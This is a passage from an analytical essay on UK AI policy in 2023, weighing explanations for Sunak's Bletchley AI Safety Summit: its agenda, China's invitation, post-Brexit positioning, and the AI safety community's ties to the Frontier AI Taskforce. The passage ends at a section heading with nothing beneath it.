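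Hogarth's influence after June is much clearer. The government had asked him to make safety research "a key focus", and within three months it was almost all the Taskforce did. He told the Lords that "we have chosen to prioritise" security risks, and that he had learned from start-ups to concentrate on one thing at a time. A chair with the same instructions but less interest in extreme risk might have produced some research for the summit and then gone back to the public service pilots.

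## How the decision to host a global summit was made

Sunak announced on 7 June 2023 that Britain would host the summit "this autumn". The UK government gave no exact date, venue or guest list, and described the subject loosely as the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". It narrowed the agenda and invited China later.

### Who first suggested a summit

The two accounts of the Downing Street meeting on 24 May differ on where the idea for a global summit came from. According to Ritchie and colleagues, who rely on the Politico journalist Vincent Manancourt, the three chief executives argued that Britain could lead one. In TIME's account, Sunak invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

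Both accounts date from well over a year after the meeting, and both seem to place details in the spring that were settled later. TIME reports that in May Britain was planning a summit for November, but two weeks later the government was still promising only "autumn". Ritchie and colleagues write that Sunak announced in June that the summit would take place at Bletchley Park in November, but the government settled the place and dates later. TIME gives no source for the invitation, and the rival version depends on a single article.

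The accounts agree that a summit came up in the conversation on 24 May, and both may be right about who said what. The executives could have urged Britain to bring governments together, and Sunak could have replied that he was already considering a summit and hoped they would attend. But if planning had begun by then, it cannot have gone far, because the June announcement gave so little detail and Sunak did not name anyone to lead the preparations until August.

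The companies did not need to persuade Sunak that governments should talk to each other about AI. At a press conference with President Biden on 8 June, Sunak said the two of them had discussed AI in Hiroshima, a few days before the executives came to Downing Street. He said they were "aligned in wanting to discuss with other countries what those guardrails should be" (Biden (2023), in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*). The companies may have persuaded him that Britain should be the host, although a Lords committee had made a similar suggestion in 2018.

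In later evidence to MPs, Clifford said that the prime minister decided to hold the summit "in the summer", but did not mention who had proposed it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Hassabis and Amodei both supplied approving quotations for the announcement of 7 June, so No 10 must have told them beforehand, but it would have done that whoever thought of the idea.

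The executives probably encouraged Sunak to host a summit, and he probably needed little encouragement. A Downing Street paper that mentioned a summit before the 24 May meeting would show that the idea did not start with the executives there, but no such paper seems to be public.

### Biden's support

Sunak announced the summit during a visit to Washington. American support was essential because most of the leading companies were American, and he got it quickly. On 8 June Biden told reporters that the United States was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall", and that there was no country he had greater faith in to negotiate a way through. The UK government's *UK and US launch first of its kind economic partnership* was more restrained, describing the summit only as "welcomed by the US".

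Biden worried that AI could do great damage if nobody controlled it, and mentioned industry leaders' concern that machines might begin to think for themselves. But the one measure he named was a watermark on everything AI produces, which mainly addresses deception, so he did not seem to have the later agenda in mind. Sunak compared the effort to the United Nations climate conferences, where countries meet regularly to make commitments and share research. At this stage the two leaders had agreed that Britain should convene other countries, but not what those countries should discuss.

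The timing also suited Sunak politically. The Conservatives had promised a full free trade agreement with the United States at the last election, and a BBC reporter asked him at the press conference whether the more limited economic partnership he had just announced was an admission of failure. A summit that Biden supported gave him another result to show from the trip. This may explain why he announced the summit that week, before working out the details, but it does little to explain why he wanted to hold one.

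Biden's support did not guarantee that senior Americans would attend. The Institute for Government (2023) reported on 26 October, six days before the summit, that Vice President Kamala Harris had confirmed her attendance only that day and that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had still not confirmed hers.

### The organisers and the venue

On 10 August the government chose Clifford, who knew the technology companies, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat who knew how governments negotiate, to lead the preparations. Their job was to rally political leaders, companies and experts, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). Neither was working in government full-time. Black was on leave from the civil service as a fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and Clifford later told MPs that both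 of them had been "hauled in from outside".

By then two months had passed since the announcement, and the summit was fewer than 12 weeks away. The government chose Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* called the site one of the birthplaces of computer science. Wartime codebreakers had used Colossus, one of the first programmable electronic computers, there. The choice let Britain claim to have been present when the technology began, which was useful for a host with only one of the leading AI companies.

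### Why the government was in a hurry

Clifford explained the urgency to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much, and he called the period before their release "the calm before the storm". More investment generally produced more capable models, but even the developers could not predict what a particular model would be able to do. The companies would also make the new models widely available by default.

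Clifford also thought that competition would make the companies less careful. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he considered responsible. But at that time OpenAI was the only significant company with a chatbot of this kind. With rivals in the market, a company would lose sales for each month it spent testing.

This argument is a reason to hold a summit in 2023 instead of waiting for the United Nations, whose processes Clifford described as slow. But it depends on a forecast about spending, and a model that costs 100 times as much is not necessarily 100 times as dangerous. An early summit also suited the prime minister, who had to face an election by January 2025. Both reasons could have mattered, and the date does not show which mattered more.

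### The narrow agenda

By the end of September the government had made the agenda much more specific. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the main focus to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. The talks would mostly cover frontier AI, but also a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities.

Officials acknowledged that AI could cause other harms, including misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but thought these were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on AI, and the British government did not want to duplicate their work. This divided the work sensibly and gave Britain a subject that no other body clearly led.

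Clifford gave MPs another reason for concentrating on the most powerful models. Small firms build products on models that cost far too much for them to develop themselves, so he thought the large company that made a model should have to prove it safe. He rejected the charge that this was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, and argued that a company building something unusually powerful "should face unusual scrutiny". This is a fair answer to the claim that the summit set out to protect large companies from small ones, but it is less convincing as evidence that the government was tough on large companies, because they faced only scrutiny they had agreed to.

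### The dispute over present harms

Critics objected to this agenda before the summit began. The Institute for Government described complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the Commons committee, told the officials that some organisations felt left out.

Clifford replied that the organisers had included the subjects they were accused of ignoring. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he considered bias a safety risk, along with misinformation and election interference. The summit had included sessions on the risks of integrating AI into society, and AISI researchers had opened one roundtable by demonstrating bias in a model, which gave less ambitious advice to users whose questions contained hints that they were working class. Clifford also disliked the distinction between short-term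 and long-term risks, because he expected much more powerful models within a year. Emran Mian of DSIT said that people had "massively oversold" the division between campaigners worried about the present and technologists worried about extinction.

The organisers did not exclude present harms, as the demonstration shows. But Clifford's broad definition of safety is hard to reconcile with the government's September paper, which said that other forums should deal with bias and misinformation. Either the organisers widened the programme in response to criticism, or they described the same programme more generously afterwards. Clifford acknowledged that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that countries still disagreed about whether bias and discrimination were safety issues. So the critics were right about the emphasis, but not if they meant that nobody discussed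 anything else.

Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, argued that if the summit was leaving present harms to domestic policy, that policy needed to work. He said public bodies had published only six reports under the government's voluntary standard for disclosing their use of algorithms, more than a year after it began. He asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian could not tell him, and said the government would consider this in its response to the White Paper consultation. Clark contrasted this with the detailed instructions on present uses of AI that the White House was preparing for American agencies.

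Ministers left an AI bill out of the November 2023 King's Speech, which set out the government's programme of legislation. The international case for limiting the summit to frontier AI was reasonable, but at home the government put much more effort into frontier AI than into the harms it had said it would handle by other means.

### The guest list

The government planned for about 100 participants, saying the discussion needed to be "small and focused". To hear from more people, it arranged four events in October with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK, as well as online question sessions with Clifford and Donelan. About 150 representatives attended over the two days, according to the chair's statement published by the UK government.

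The second day had a separate invitation list for companies. Clifford said that he and his colleagues invited nine developers, starting with the seven that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They added Elon Musk's AI company and the French start-up Mistral, the latter because it favoured open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

A small meeting makes frank discussion easier, but the guest list also affects which disagreements people hear. Mistral's invitation suggests the organisers wanted at least one company that might disagree with the larger developers. Clifford told MPs that open source had been one of the hardest subjects. Its supporters value transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology, while its opponents point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. Another unresolved question was what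 countries without large AI developers should do about the concentration of power in the few countries that had them.

### The invitation to China

In June the UK government had said that "likeminded allies" and companies should develop an international framework for AI. Inviting China to the summit went beyond that group and caused Sunak trouble in his own party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader and one of the Conservative hawks who opposed the invitation, said in a Channel 4 News interview cited by Ritchie and colleagues that China should not be there. According to Edelman Global Advisory's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Sunak was under significant pressure from some in his party to withdraw the invitation. His team also did not know whether China would accept, so he risked a quarrel within his party followed by a public refusal from China.

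Not everyone opposed the invitation. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the Commons committee, said he thought it was sensible. But Sunak was an unpopular leader who needed his party's support, and he could easily have avoided the argument.

Sunak's team reasoned that an agreement without China would mean far less. That is consistent with a desire for prestige as well as a fear of global danger, and Edelman Global Advisory called China's presence "a huge diplomatic win". The invitation therefore shows that Sunak was willing to accept political damage for a more important summit, but it does not by itself show why he wanted one.

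Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that China took a full part in the first day's discussions. The second day had two parallel tracks. Sunak chaired one on security cooperation and model testing, which was only for allies and companies. China attended the other, which Donelan chaired for ministers from all the countries present and which dealt mainly with a shared scientific report.

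*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended closed meetings that day, but that nobody publicly acknowledged it at the time. Sunak had already gained the publicity of China's support when the declaration came out on the first day. A private session on a scientific report offered no more, and could have given his Conservative critics something else to complain about. The organisers may have kept quiet to suit Beijing or to avoid annoying those critics. Either way, they seem to have wanted China's help with the work as well as its name on the declaration. This is modest evidence that the government took the risks seriously.

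Clifford denied that any disagreement had kept China out of the other session. He said the organisers had decided early on to limit it to countries with shared values and a long history of security cooperation. He also argued that the two markets were separate, since Chinese AI companies served customers only in China and Western ones only outside it. That argument works for chatbots, which a company can withhold from foreign users, but not for open-source models, which people abroad can download as soon as they are published. A sceptic might therefore say that a government truly afraid of catastrophe would have wanted Chinese models tested too.

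The tests drew on secret knowledge of biological and cyber weapons, which no British prime minister was likely to share with Beijing. China's exclusion shows that Sunak's concern about AI had to fit within existing security policy, as one would expect even if the concern was sincere. Clifford hoped that the two sides' testing standards would become more similar over time.

### What the summit agreed

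The Bletchley Declaration came out on 1 November. Sources give different numbers of signatories only because they count the European Union differently. The UK government (2023) and *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) both list 28 countries and the EU. Ritchie and colleagues include the EU in their total of 29 signatories. TIME's reference to "29 nations" is slightly wrong because the EU is not a nation. Ritchie and colleagues also mention 27 countries in attendance, probably because they left out the host.

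The declaration's signatories agreed that frontier AI posed particular risks, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that governments should work together on them. Clifford told MPs that it covered catastrophic risks, as Sunak had wanted, as well as harms to society. The declaration created no formal obligations, and Clifford admitted that the negotiators had kept it "relatively high-level". But he said that in the summer he and his colleagues would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

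In the more practical testing agreement of 2 November, the nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Clifford listed the governments involved as the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. He said governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. Access to a chatbot would be enough if the company planned to offer nothing more, but governments should test the whole model if the company planned to publish it. The agreement was voluntary, and Clifford told the committee that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

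All 28 countries also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat in DSIT would help write it. The report would summarise existing research without making recommendations. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the expert panel went on to produce an International AI Safety Report.

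Early assessments of the summit were mostly favourable. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough". The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the summit "a very good idea" and praised how Sunak's team ran it, but found that both the declaration and the testing agreement gave little detail. Black was a fellow at the school, so its praise deserves a little less weight than its criticism.

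The last result was a series of further summits. South Korea agreed to host the next one in about six months and France another in about a year. Clifford called the shorter interval "a bit of a coup", because the Korean meeting would take place shortly before he expected the next generation of models. He told MPs that both hosts had accepted on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits. But none of the later summits listed in *AI Safety Summit 2023*, an encyclopedia entry, had "safety" in its title. South Korea held an "AI Seoul Summit" in 2024, France an "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026.

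## Post-Brexit positioning as an explanation

Alliance News' *UK PM Sunak talks Ukraine with Biden, seeks to boost post-Brexit UK* (2023) reported that Sunak visited the White House on 8 June 2023 partly to improve Britain's "post-Brexit brand", and that AI was part of that effort. According to the post-Brexit explanation, he took up AI safety mainly because Britain needed a field in which it could lead.

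### A role for a country outside the EU

The EU's rules influence products far beyond its borders, because companies want to sell in its large market and often find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. Britain had helped to write those rules as a member, but by 2023 it had left. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) noted that American and EU officials met in Sweden that May to discuss AI rules without Britain.

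Britain's AI industry was too small to make up for this. It attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a third of China's total and less than a tenth of America's, according to Stanford University figures in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

The UK had a leading laboratory, strong universities, experienced diplomats and a government that could act without waiting for a larger bloc to agree. Such a country can gain influence with modest resources by bringing other countries together. But it needs a subject that no bigger power already leads, and in early 2023 nobody led on extreme risk from frontier models. If the plan worked, British ministers would have a reason to act as intermediaries between the US and China, and AI companies would have another reason to open offices in London.

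### What ministers said about Brexit and growth

Ministers were making parts of this argument before Sunak took office. Ritchie and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, a minister in Johnson's government, who wrote in July 2021 that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". Donelan wrote in the foreword to the UK government's White Paper, "Having exited the European Union we are free" to choose an approach that would make Britain an AI superpower. She expected that approach to give foreign AI businesses a strong incentive to come.

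Sunak said something similar at a press conference with Biden in June. He acknowledged that some people had wondered what kind of partner Britain would be outside the EU, and answered in part that it could now regulate technologies like AI "more quickly and flexibly". In the same remarks he announced £14 billion of new American investment.

Sunak had good economic reasons to want that money. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, was warning of limited productivity growth and stagnant business investment, and that Sunak looked to technology for growth. He said at the Royal Society in October that leading the world in safe AI would attract more of the new jobs and investment.

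These statements are weaker evidence than they appear. Conservative ministers had taken Britain out of the EU, so they had a reason to present almost any policy as a benefit of leaving. Britain also didn't need to leave the EU to hold a summit or test models. France, an EU member, has since hosted a summit, and Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* lists it among the seven countries that set up AI safety institutes after Britain. Brexit did free Britain from the EU's AI Act and give it a stronger motive to seek influence elsewhere.

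The bigger difficulty is that the government's post-Brexit ambition to lead on AI predates its focus on frontier risk. Britain had been outside the EU since 2020, and in the March 2023 White Paper ministers already wanted to "lead the international conversation on AI governance" by demonstrating the value of their light approach. That ambition did not change between March and June, so it cannot explain why the government turned to frontier risk in those months.

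### The London Tech Week speech

Sunak came closest to presenting AI safety as a national selling point on 12 June, in a speech to technology founders and investors. *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) opens with growth, one of his five priorities for the country, and his aim of making Britain the best place in the world to start and invest in technology businesses. He said innovators should choose Britain because it had leaders who understood them. He then announced that HSBC was launching a new technology bank headquartered in Britain.

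Sunak raised the dangers of AI about halfway through the speech, in only a few sentences. He then set out a plan for safety research at home, cooperation abroad and AI in public services, and described all of it as part of "making this the best country in the world for tech".

He also said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* took this as a bid to host a global regulator, and Bloomberg had reported days earlier that he hoped for a global watchdog in London. He therefore hoped to host a body that would write global rules, although he did not want new rules for AI companies at home. This is what a prime minister interested mainly in prestige would want, because a headquarters brings status and jobs without imposing anything special on British firms. But fear of a global danger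 might also be a reason to start with an international body, since national rules would not stop companies elsewhere.

In the speech, Sunak said that with the Taskforce's £100 million Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He had announced this money in April, mainly for national capability and adoption, and the government had not yet announced the Taskforce's new purpose. Sunak evidently cared about the ranking, since he was already counting the whole sum as safety funding to claim first place.

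Sunak changed the order of his reasons to suit his audience, so neither this speech nor the one he gave at the Royal Society shows which reason mattered more to him. At the Royal Society he put the dangers first and added later that safety leadership was "also the right thing economically".

### The refusal to "rush to regulate"

At the Royal Society, Sunak gave two reasons for not legislating yet. He first said it was "a point of principle" that government should presume in favour of innovation. He then added that "in any case" nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

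The positioning argument explains this policy well. The EU was preparing to place legal duties on AI developers, while a company that let British experts test its models gained some credibility and a seat at the summit without risking a fine. Donelan had warned in the White Paper that legislating too early would burden businesses, and the companies had their own reasons to agree. Britain could therefore use testing and diplomacy to distinguish itself from the EU without giving investors a reason to leave.

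Sunak's second reason was also reasonable. Ritchie and colleagues describe how EU negotiators struggled to define which models might pose risks to society as a whole. They settled at first on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold only a handful had crossed at the time. Researchers were still debating how any such definition could keep up with better algorithms. Legislation is also slow. The EU published its first white paper on AI in February 2020, but the AI Act did not come into force until August 2024. A British bill drafted in the summer of 2023 might well have come too late for the models Clifford expected companies to release the following year.

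Gill (2023) defended the delay on similar grounds in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment written for the Institute for Government the week before the summit. He thought the government was right to understand the facts before choosing a solution, and that waiting kept it agile.

However, uncertainty is a better argument against rules on how to build a model than against a duty to tell the government about it. Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law for emergencies such as war, to impose such a duty (Biden and Harris, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment*). British ministers had consulted on a reporting duty in March. It would not have required anyone to decide what makes a model safe, and it would have reduced the ignorance Sunak complained about. He may have thought that voluntary access made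 it unnecessary, and he would probably have needed a new law, whereas Biden could use an existing one. Still, he didn't propose even this, which suggests that the presumption in favour of innovation mattered at least as much as the immature science.

Labour made a blunter version of this criticism. Ritchie and colleagues quote Peter Kyle, the shadow technology minister, who called for binding requirements on the companies building powerful AI and described Sunak as an "inaction man". Kyle said it was not good enough to warn the public of risks that "could end our way of life" and then promise not to rush. The gap between the warning and the policy was real, though an opposition spokesman would be expected to criticise it. A sincere but cautious prime minister might have left that gap open for a year or two while his testers learned more, whereas one who cared mainly about investment would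 have been happy to leave it open for longer.

The refusal to legislate makes more sense as a way to attract investment than as a way to gain influence. The EU is influential on technology largely because its rules are binding. Anand Menon, the director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg at the end of the summit that Britain would need to start regulating soon if it wanted to stay ahead. In February 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that if Britain moved too slowly, other countries might increasingly set the terms of regulation. Ministers partly accepted the point that month, saying they expected every country to eventually want binding requirements on the most capable systems, but they kept the voluntary approach for the time being.

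### Why extreme risk and not ethics

The wish to lead explains less about why the government chose frontier risk as its subject. May's government and the Lords committee that proposed a London summit had both wanted Britain to lead through the ethical use of AI, and Johnson had told the United Nations that Britain was a global leader in "ethical and responsible technology". If positioning had been the main motive in 2023, Sunak could have held a summit on trustworthy AI, with less ridicule and fewer complaints that he was neglecting present harms.

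A defender of the positioning argument can reply that Britain could no longer make AI ethics its specialty. The EU was writing its AI Act, and Britain was just one of many members of the other bodies already working on AI, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. No government or international body had specialised in catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Britain had experts on it in its universities, security services and DeepMind.

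The best evidence for this reply is *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023), a government plan for winning influence through technology, which Donelan and James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, presented on 22 March. The ministers promised "regulatory diplomacy", wanted international rules to come from "coalition, not intimidation", and hoped that by 2030 polls would show Britain recognised as one of the top three science and technology nations. They admitted that Britain could not lead in every technology and said it should concentrate on those where it was strong or where the stakes were highest.

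In the strategy's section on AI, officials promised a "proactive approach to AI safety and existential risks". They said that general AI systems would bring challenges well beyond those of existing AI, and proposed to start an international dialogue about them. This is close to a description of the Bletchley summit. The strategy came out a month before risk first appeared in Sunak's list of meetings, and on the same day as the pause letter, so officials must have written it before that spring's public warnings. Rachovitsa describes Britain's later work on AI safety as in line with the strategy.

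But the dialogue on general AI was the last of the strategy's five international priorities for AI, and ministers gave it no budget, date or venue. Most of the section on these priorities covers familiar subjects such as bias, privacy, technical standards and the barriers to "ethical AI". A week later the same secretary of state published the White Paper, which put growth first. No public document shows that Sunak or his advisers had the strategy in mind when they decided to hold a summit.

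The government's wording also suggests that post-Brexit positioning may be only part of the explanation. Ministers wanted to steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction", the same phrase that Johnson's government had used in the National AI Strategy of 2021, and the idea probably came from that document. If so, officials considered extreme risk as a possible role for Britain partly because somebody sympathetic to the AI safety community's concerns had put it into policy two years before. Officials looking only for a subject that no other country had claimed might not have thought of it.

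A leadership role can be vacant because other governments consider the subject embarrassing or far-fetched. To choose frontier AI risk, Sunak had to believe either that the danger was real or that other leaders would soon think so. The extinction statement of 30 May, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, made the second belief much safer. Even so, emphasising the dangers of AI was an unusual way to advertise a country to investors. Two days before Sunak announced the summit, Clifford told TalkTV that within two years AI could help create weapons or cyber attacks able to "kill many humans", Bloomberg reported.

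Some people who also wanted national advantage thought that focusing on extreme risk was the wrong way to pursue it. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarises a Lords report that found the government too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that Britain would otherwise lose international influence and come to depend on foreign technology firms. The peers may have been wrong, but their report shows that extreme risk was not an obvious choice for a government seeking influence.

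Sanchez-Graells had described British policy as a search for a "digital Brexit dividend", but he did not use that motive to explain the change in June. He wrote that claims about an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. The two accounts probably fit together best if Sunak first started to take the warnings seriously, and the absence of another leader then made the subject much more attractive. It is harder to see how that absence alone would have made him take the warnings seriously.

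### How America and Europe responded

Early on, reporters suggested to Sunak that a mid-sized country could achieve little while America and the EU were considering their own responses. He replied that Britain "happens to be a global leader in AI", according to The Independent. Biden was content in June to let Sunak lead the preparations, but by late October the Americans were presenting themselves as the leaders.

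The Biden administration sought the leading role on AI that Sunak wanted for Britain. *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) said that Vice President Harris's trip to the summit would advance the administration's own "global leadership" on AI. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, Biden signed his executive order and called it the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety. At the same event, he and Harris spoke about American leadership, and Harris said that America could build global consensus "in a way that no other country can".

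On the first day of the summit, Harris spoke at the American embassy in London instead of attending. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she announced an American AI Safety Institute and offered her government's domestic policies as a model for the world. She also challenged the summit's emphasis, arguing that "AI safety" should cover the full range of harms. She agreed that AI-designed bioweapons were a profound threat, but asked whether it was not also "existential" for an old man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition.

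Menon told Bloomberg that the Americans had "cut across the summit" and that their timing was insensitive. At Bletchley, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told delegates that countries would work together but "compete as nations". Both governments denied any tension, and a British official said the Americans had told the British government about their institute months before and planned to announce it at the summit. The next day, Harris praised Sunak's "great leadership in bringing us all together" (*Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, 2023).

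If the British official was right, Sunak probably knew that an American institute was coming when he promised "the world's first AI Safety Institute" on 26 October, six days before Harris's speech. That suggests he wanted to be first. But he later welcomed the American institute and said he had wanted this kind of cooperation from the summit, though he could hardly have said anything else in public. Besides announcing its institute first, Britain gave it far more money than the Americans gave theirs, according to Ritchie and colleagues.

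Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader besides Rishi Sunak to attend the summit. Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported on 21 October that Biden, the German chancellor Olaf Scholz and the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau would not attend, and President Macron of France did not come either. The Independent reported that Downing Street had to deny that the absent leaders were snubbing Britain. The war between Israel and Hamas, which had begun in October, disrupted some plans. All the invited countries were still due to send senior representatives.

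Menon argued that the important decisions would come from meetings between America and the EU, because Britain's market was too small to give it such influence alone. The journal article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* similarly argues that British leadership would depend heavily on decisions elsewhere, particularly in the EU. Both were right about binding rules, but Britain could still be useful for work that a larger power found awkward. A senior British minister told Bloomberg that the Americans were willing to let Britain handle the difficult task of bringing countries together. China was the most difficult country to include.

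Gill concluded after the summit that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's ambition to lead and might not do so again. He thought that a flexible alternative to the EU was just what post-Brexit Britain would want to offer, but that it would carry less weight from outside the bloc. Governments often pursue influence they do not get, so this judgement of how well the strategy worked is weak evidence about whether Sunak wanted influence.

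### Votes and legacy

In the domestic version of the argument, Sunak, whose party was far behind in the polls, was trying to improve his own standing rather than Britain's. Gill suggested before the summit that Sunak might see AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy and perhaps as a distraction from problems at home. He thought this could explain why Sunak rushed to hold an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules.

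The summit would have been a strange way to win votes, since Gill doubted that voters would notice it. Before it opened, he gave its lack of electoral appeal as a reason to take Sunak at his word. Other AI issues were closer to voters' lives and to politicians' own interests. Cabinet members told Bloomberg privately that they were worried about deepfakes during the next election. A government choosing its AI policy for electoral reasons could have started with deepfakes or jobs.

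It is more plausible that Sunak wanted a legacy, but AI risk was a gamble as a way to get one. Gill pointed out that it would not help Sunak's legacy if people later decided he had overreacted.

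## Influence from the AI safety community and AI companies as an explanation

Critics of Sunak's policy have often conflated the claim that people who feared extinction steered the government with the claim that AI companies used this fear to shape or avoid regulation. In October 2023, The Citizens attributed the summit's agenda to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and many of its members and donors treat AI risk as a top cause.

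Claims about the AI safety community's influence need separate evidence from claims about the companies' influence, because the two groups often wanted different things. Some safety researchers also work for the companies, which makes it harder to tell which group influenced a given policy.

### The ties and the money

Laurie Clarke made the first claim in the title of a Politico article published on 14 September 2023, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". The article appeared a week after the Taskforce announced its advisory board and first partners. Later critics relied on it, including The Citizens and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry.

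The Citizens published a list of specific ties a month later. It reported that Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had been a technical adviser to the effective altruist grantmaker Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. At the time, Christiano worked for OpenAI and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had received extensive funding from effective altruist bodies. David Krueger, who helped the Taskforce plan its research, had received five grants totalling $2.34 million from such bodies. He had also been a career mentor for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work.

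These are close ties, and The Citizens was right to ask how the government had chosen its advisers. But the Taskforce announced both men's roles on 7 September, three months after Sunak announced the summit. The two men could have influenced which dangers the Taskforce tested for, but probably not the decision to test for dangers. The grants are also weak evidence that money changed anyone's opinion, since a funder worried about AI would be likely to choose researchers who already shared the worry.

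Funding can reveal little about a person's views. According to The Citizens, Google gave about $10 million between 2016 and 2022 to Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio still signed the pause letter, whose targets included Google.

Spiked's polemic *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made a much broader accusation, that "The weirdos have captured Westminster" with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. The money probably did influence the government, but slowly and indirectly. Donors paid for research on extreme risk when few governments were interested in it. When Sunak wanted people who could test models for dangerous abilities, many of the candidates outside the companies came from the field those donors had supported.

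### Partners and recruits

By the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partners. Four clearly belonged to the AI safety community: ARC Evals, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The other seven were the think tank RAND, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the security company Trail of Bits, the British AI companies Faculty and Advai, the Collective Intelligence Project, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for governing AI. None of the 11 was a frontier AI company. The Citizens described the funding of only one partner, ARC, and grant records might show that some of the others shared donors with it or with each other.

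The Center for AI Safety, one of the 11, had organised the extinction statement that the government echoed on 7 June. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce said it would work with the center before the summit to "interface with and enable the broader scientific community". A group that had just campaigned for governments to take extinction seriously could therefore have affected whose opinions ministers heard.

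On 18 June, the day the government announced his appointment, Ian Hogarth appealed on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers. The appeal reached effective altruists the same day, when ojorgensen (2023) shared it and the application form on the effective altruism movement's online forum, in *UK Foundation Model Task Force*. The poster said they had no connection to Hogarth or the Taskforce. The post also appeared on LessWrong, a related site where many people discuss AI risk. One reader there hoped that members with "suitable credentials" would sign up and interest a major government in existential risk. Another replied that the British government was already interested, and would be more likely to do something helpful if more LessWrong members worked for it.

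The contacts continued after the Taskforce became AISI. *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, a post on the effective altruism forum, advertises more than 20 roles, and 80,000 Hours' *UK Government, AI Security Institute* lists vacancies under the institute's new name. *AI Governance Specialist* (2023), a job advertisement from the AI safety training group BlueDot, mentions "existing relationships" with teams in the Office for AI and AISI.

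The jobs were advertised openly. Employers that need rare skills advertise where people with those skills will see it, and in June a forum member advertised the jobs without pay. The advertising still probably affected who applied, and staff help decide which dangers an organisation looks for.

In his October report, Hogarth wrote that he had learned on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area that people had been "rooting for the Taskforce behind the scenes" without his knowledge. Some researchers had urged their contacts to join, and others had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote its work. This is good evidence that a network of sympathisers helped the Taskforce, but Sunak had already created it by then.

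*The taskforce represents a startup government mindset that makes me optimistic*, a LessWrong post from that summer, describes Sunak's and Johnson's governments as "unusually open to rationalist adjacent arguments", rationalists being the community around LessWrong. Its author was confident, from "a combination of sources", that the Taskforce was aimed at extinction risk, which suggests that some people in the community had heard about the government's plans informally. But the post presents ministers as willing to listen, which fits Sunak's own interest in the subject at least as well as it fits successful lobbying.

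### What the campaigners asked for

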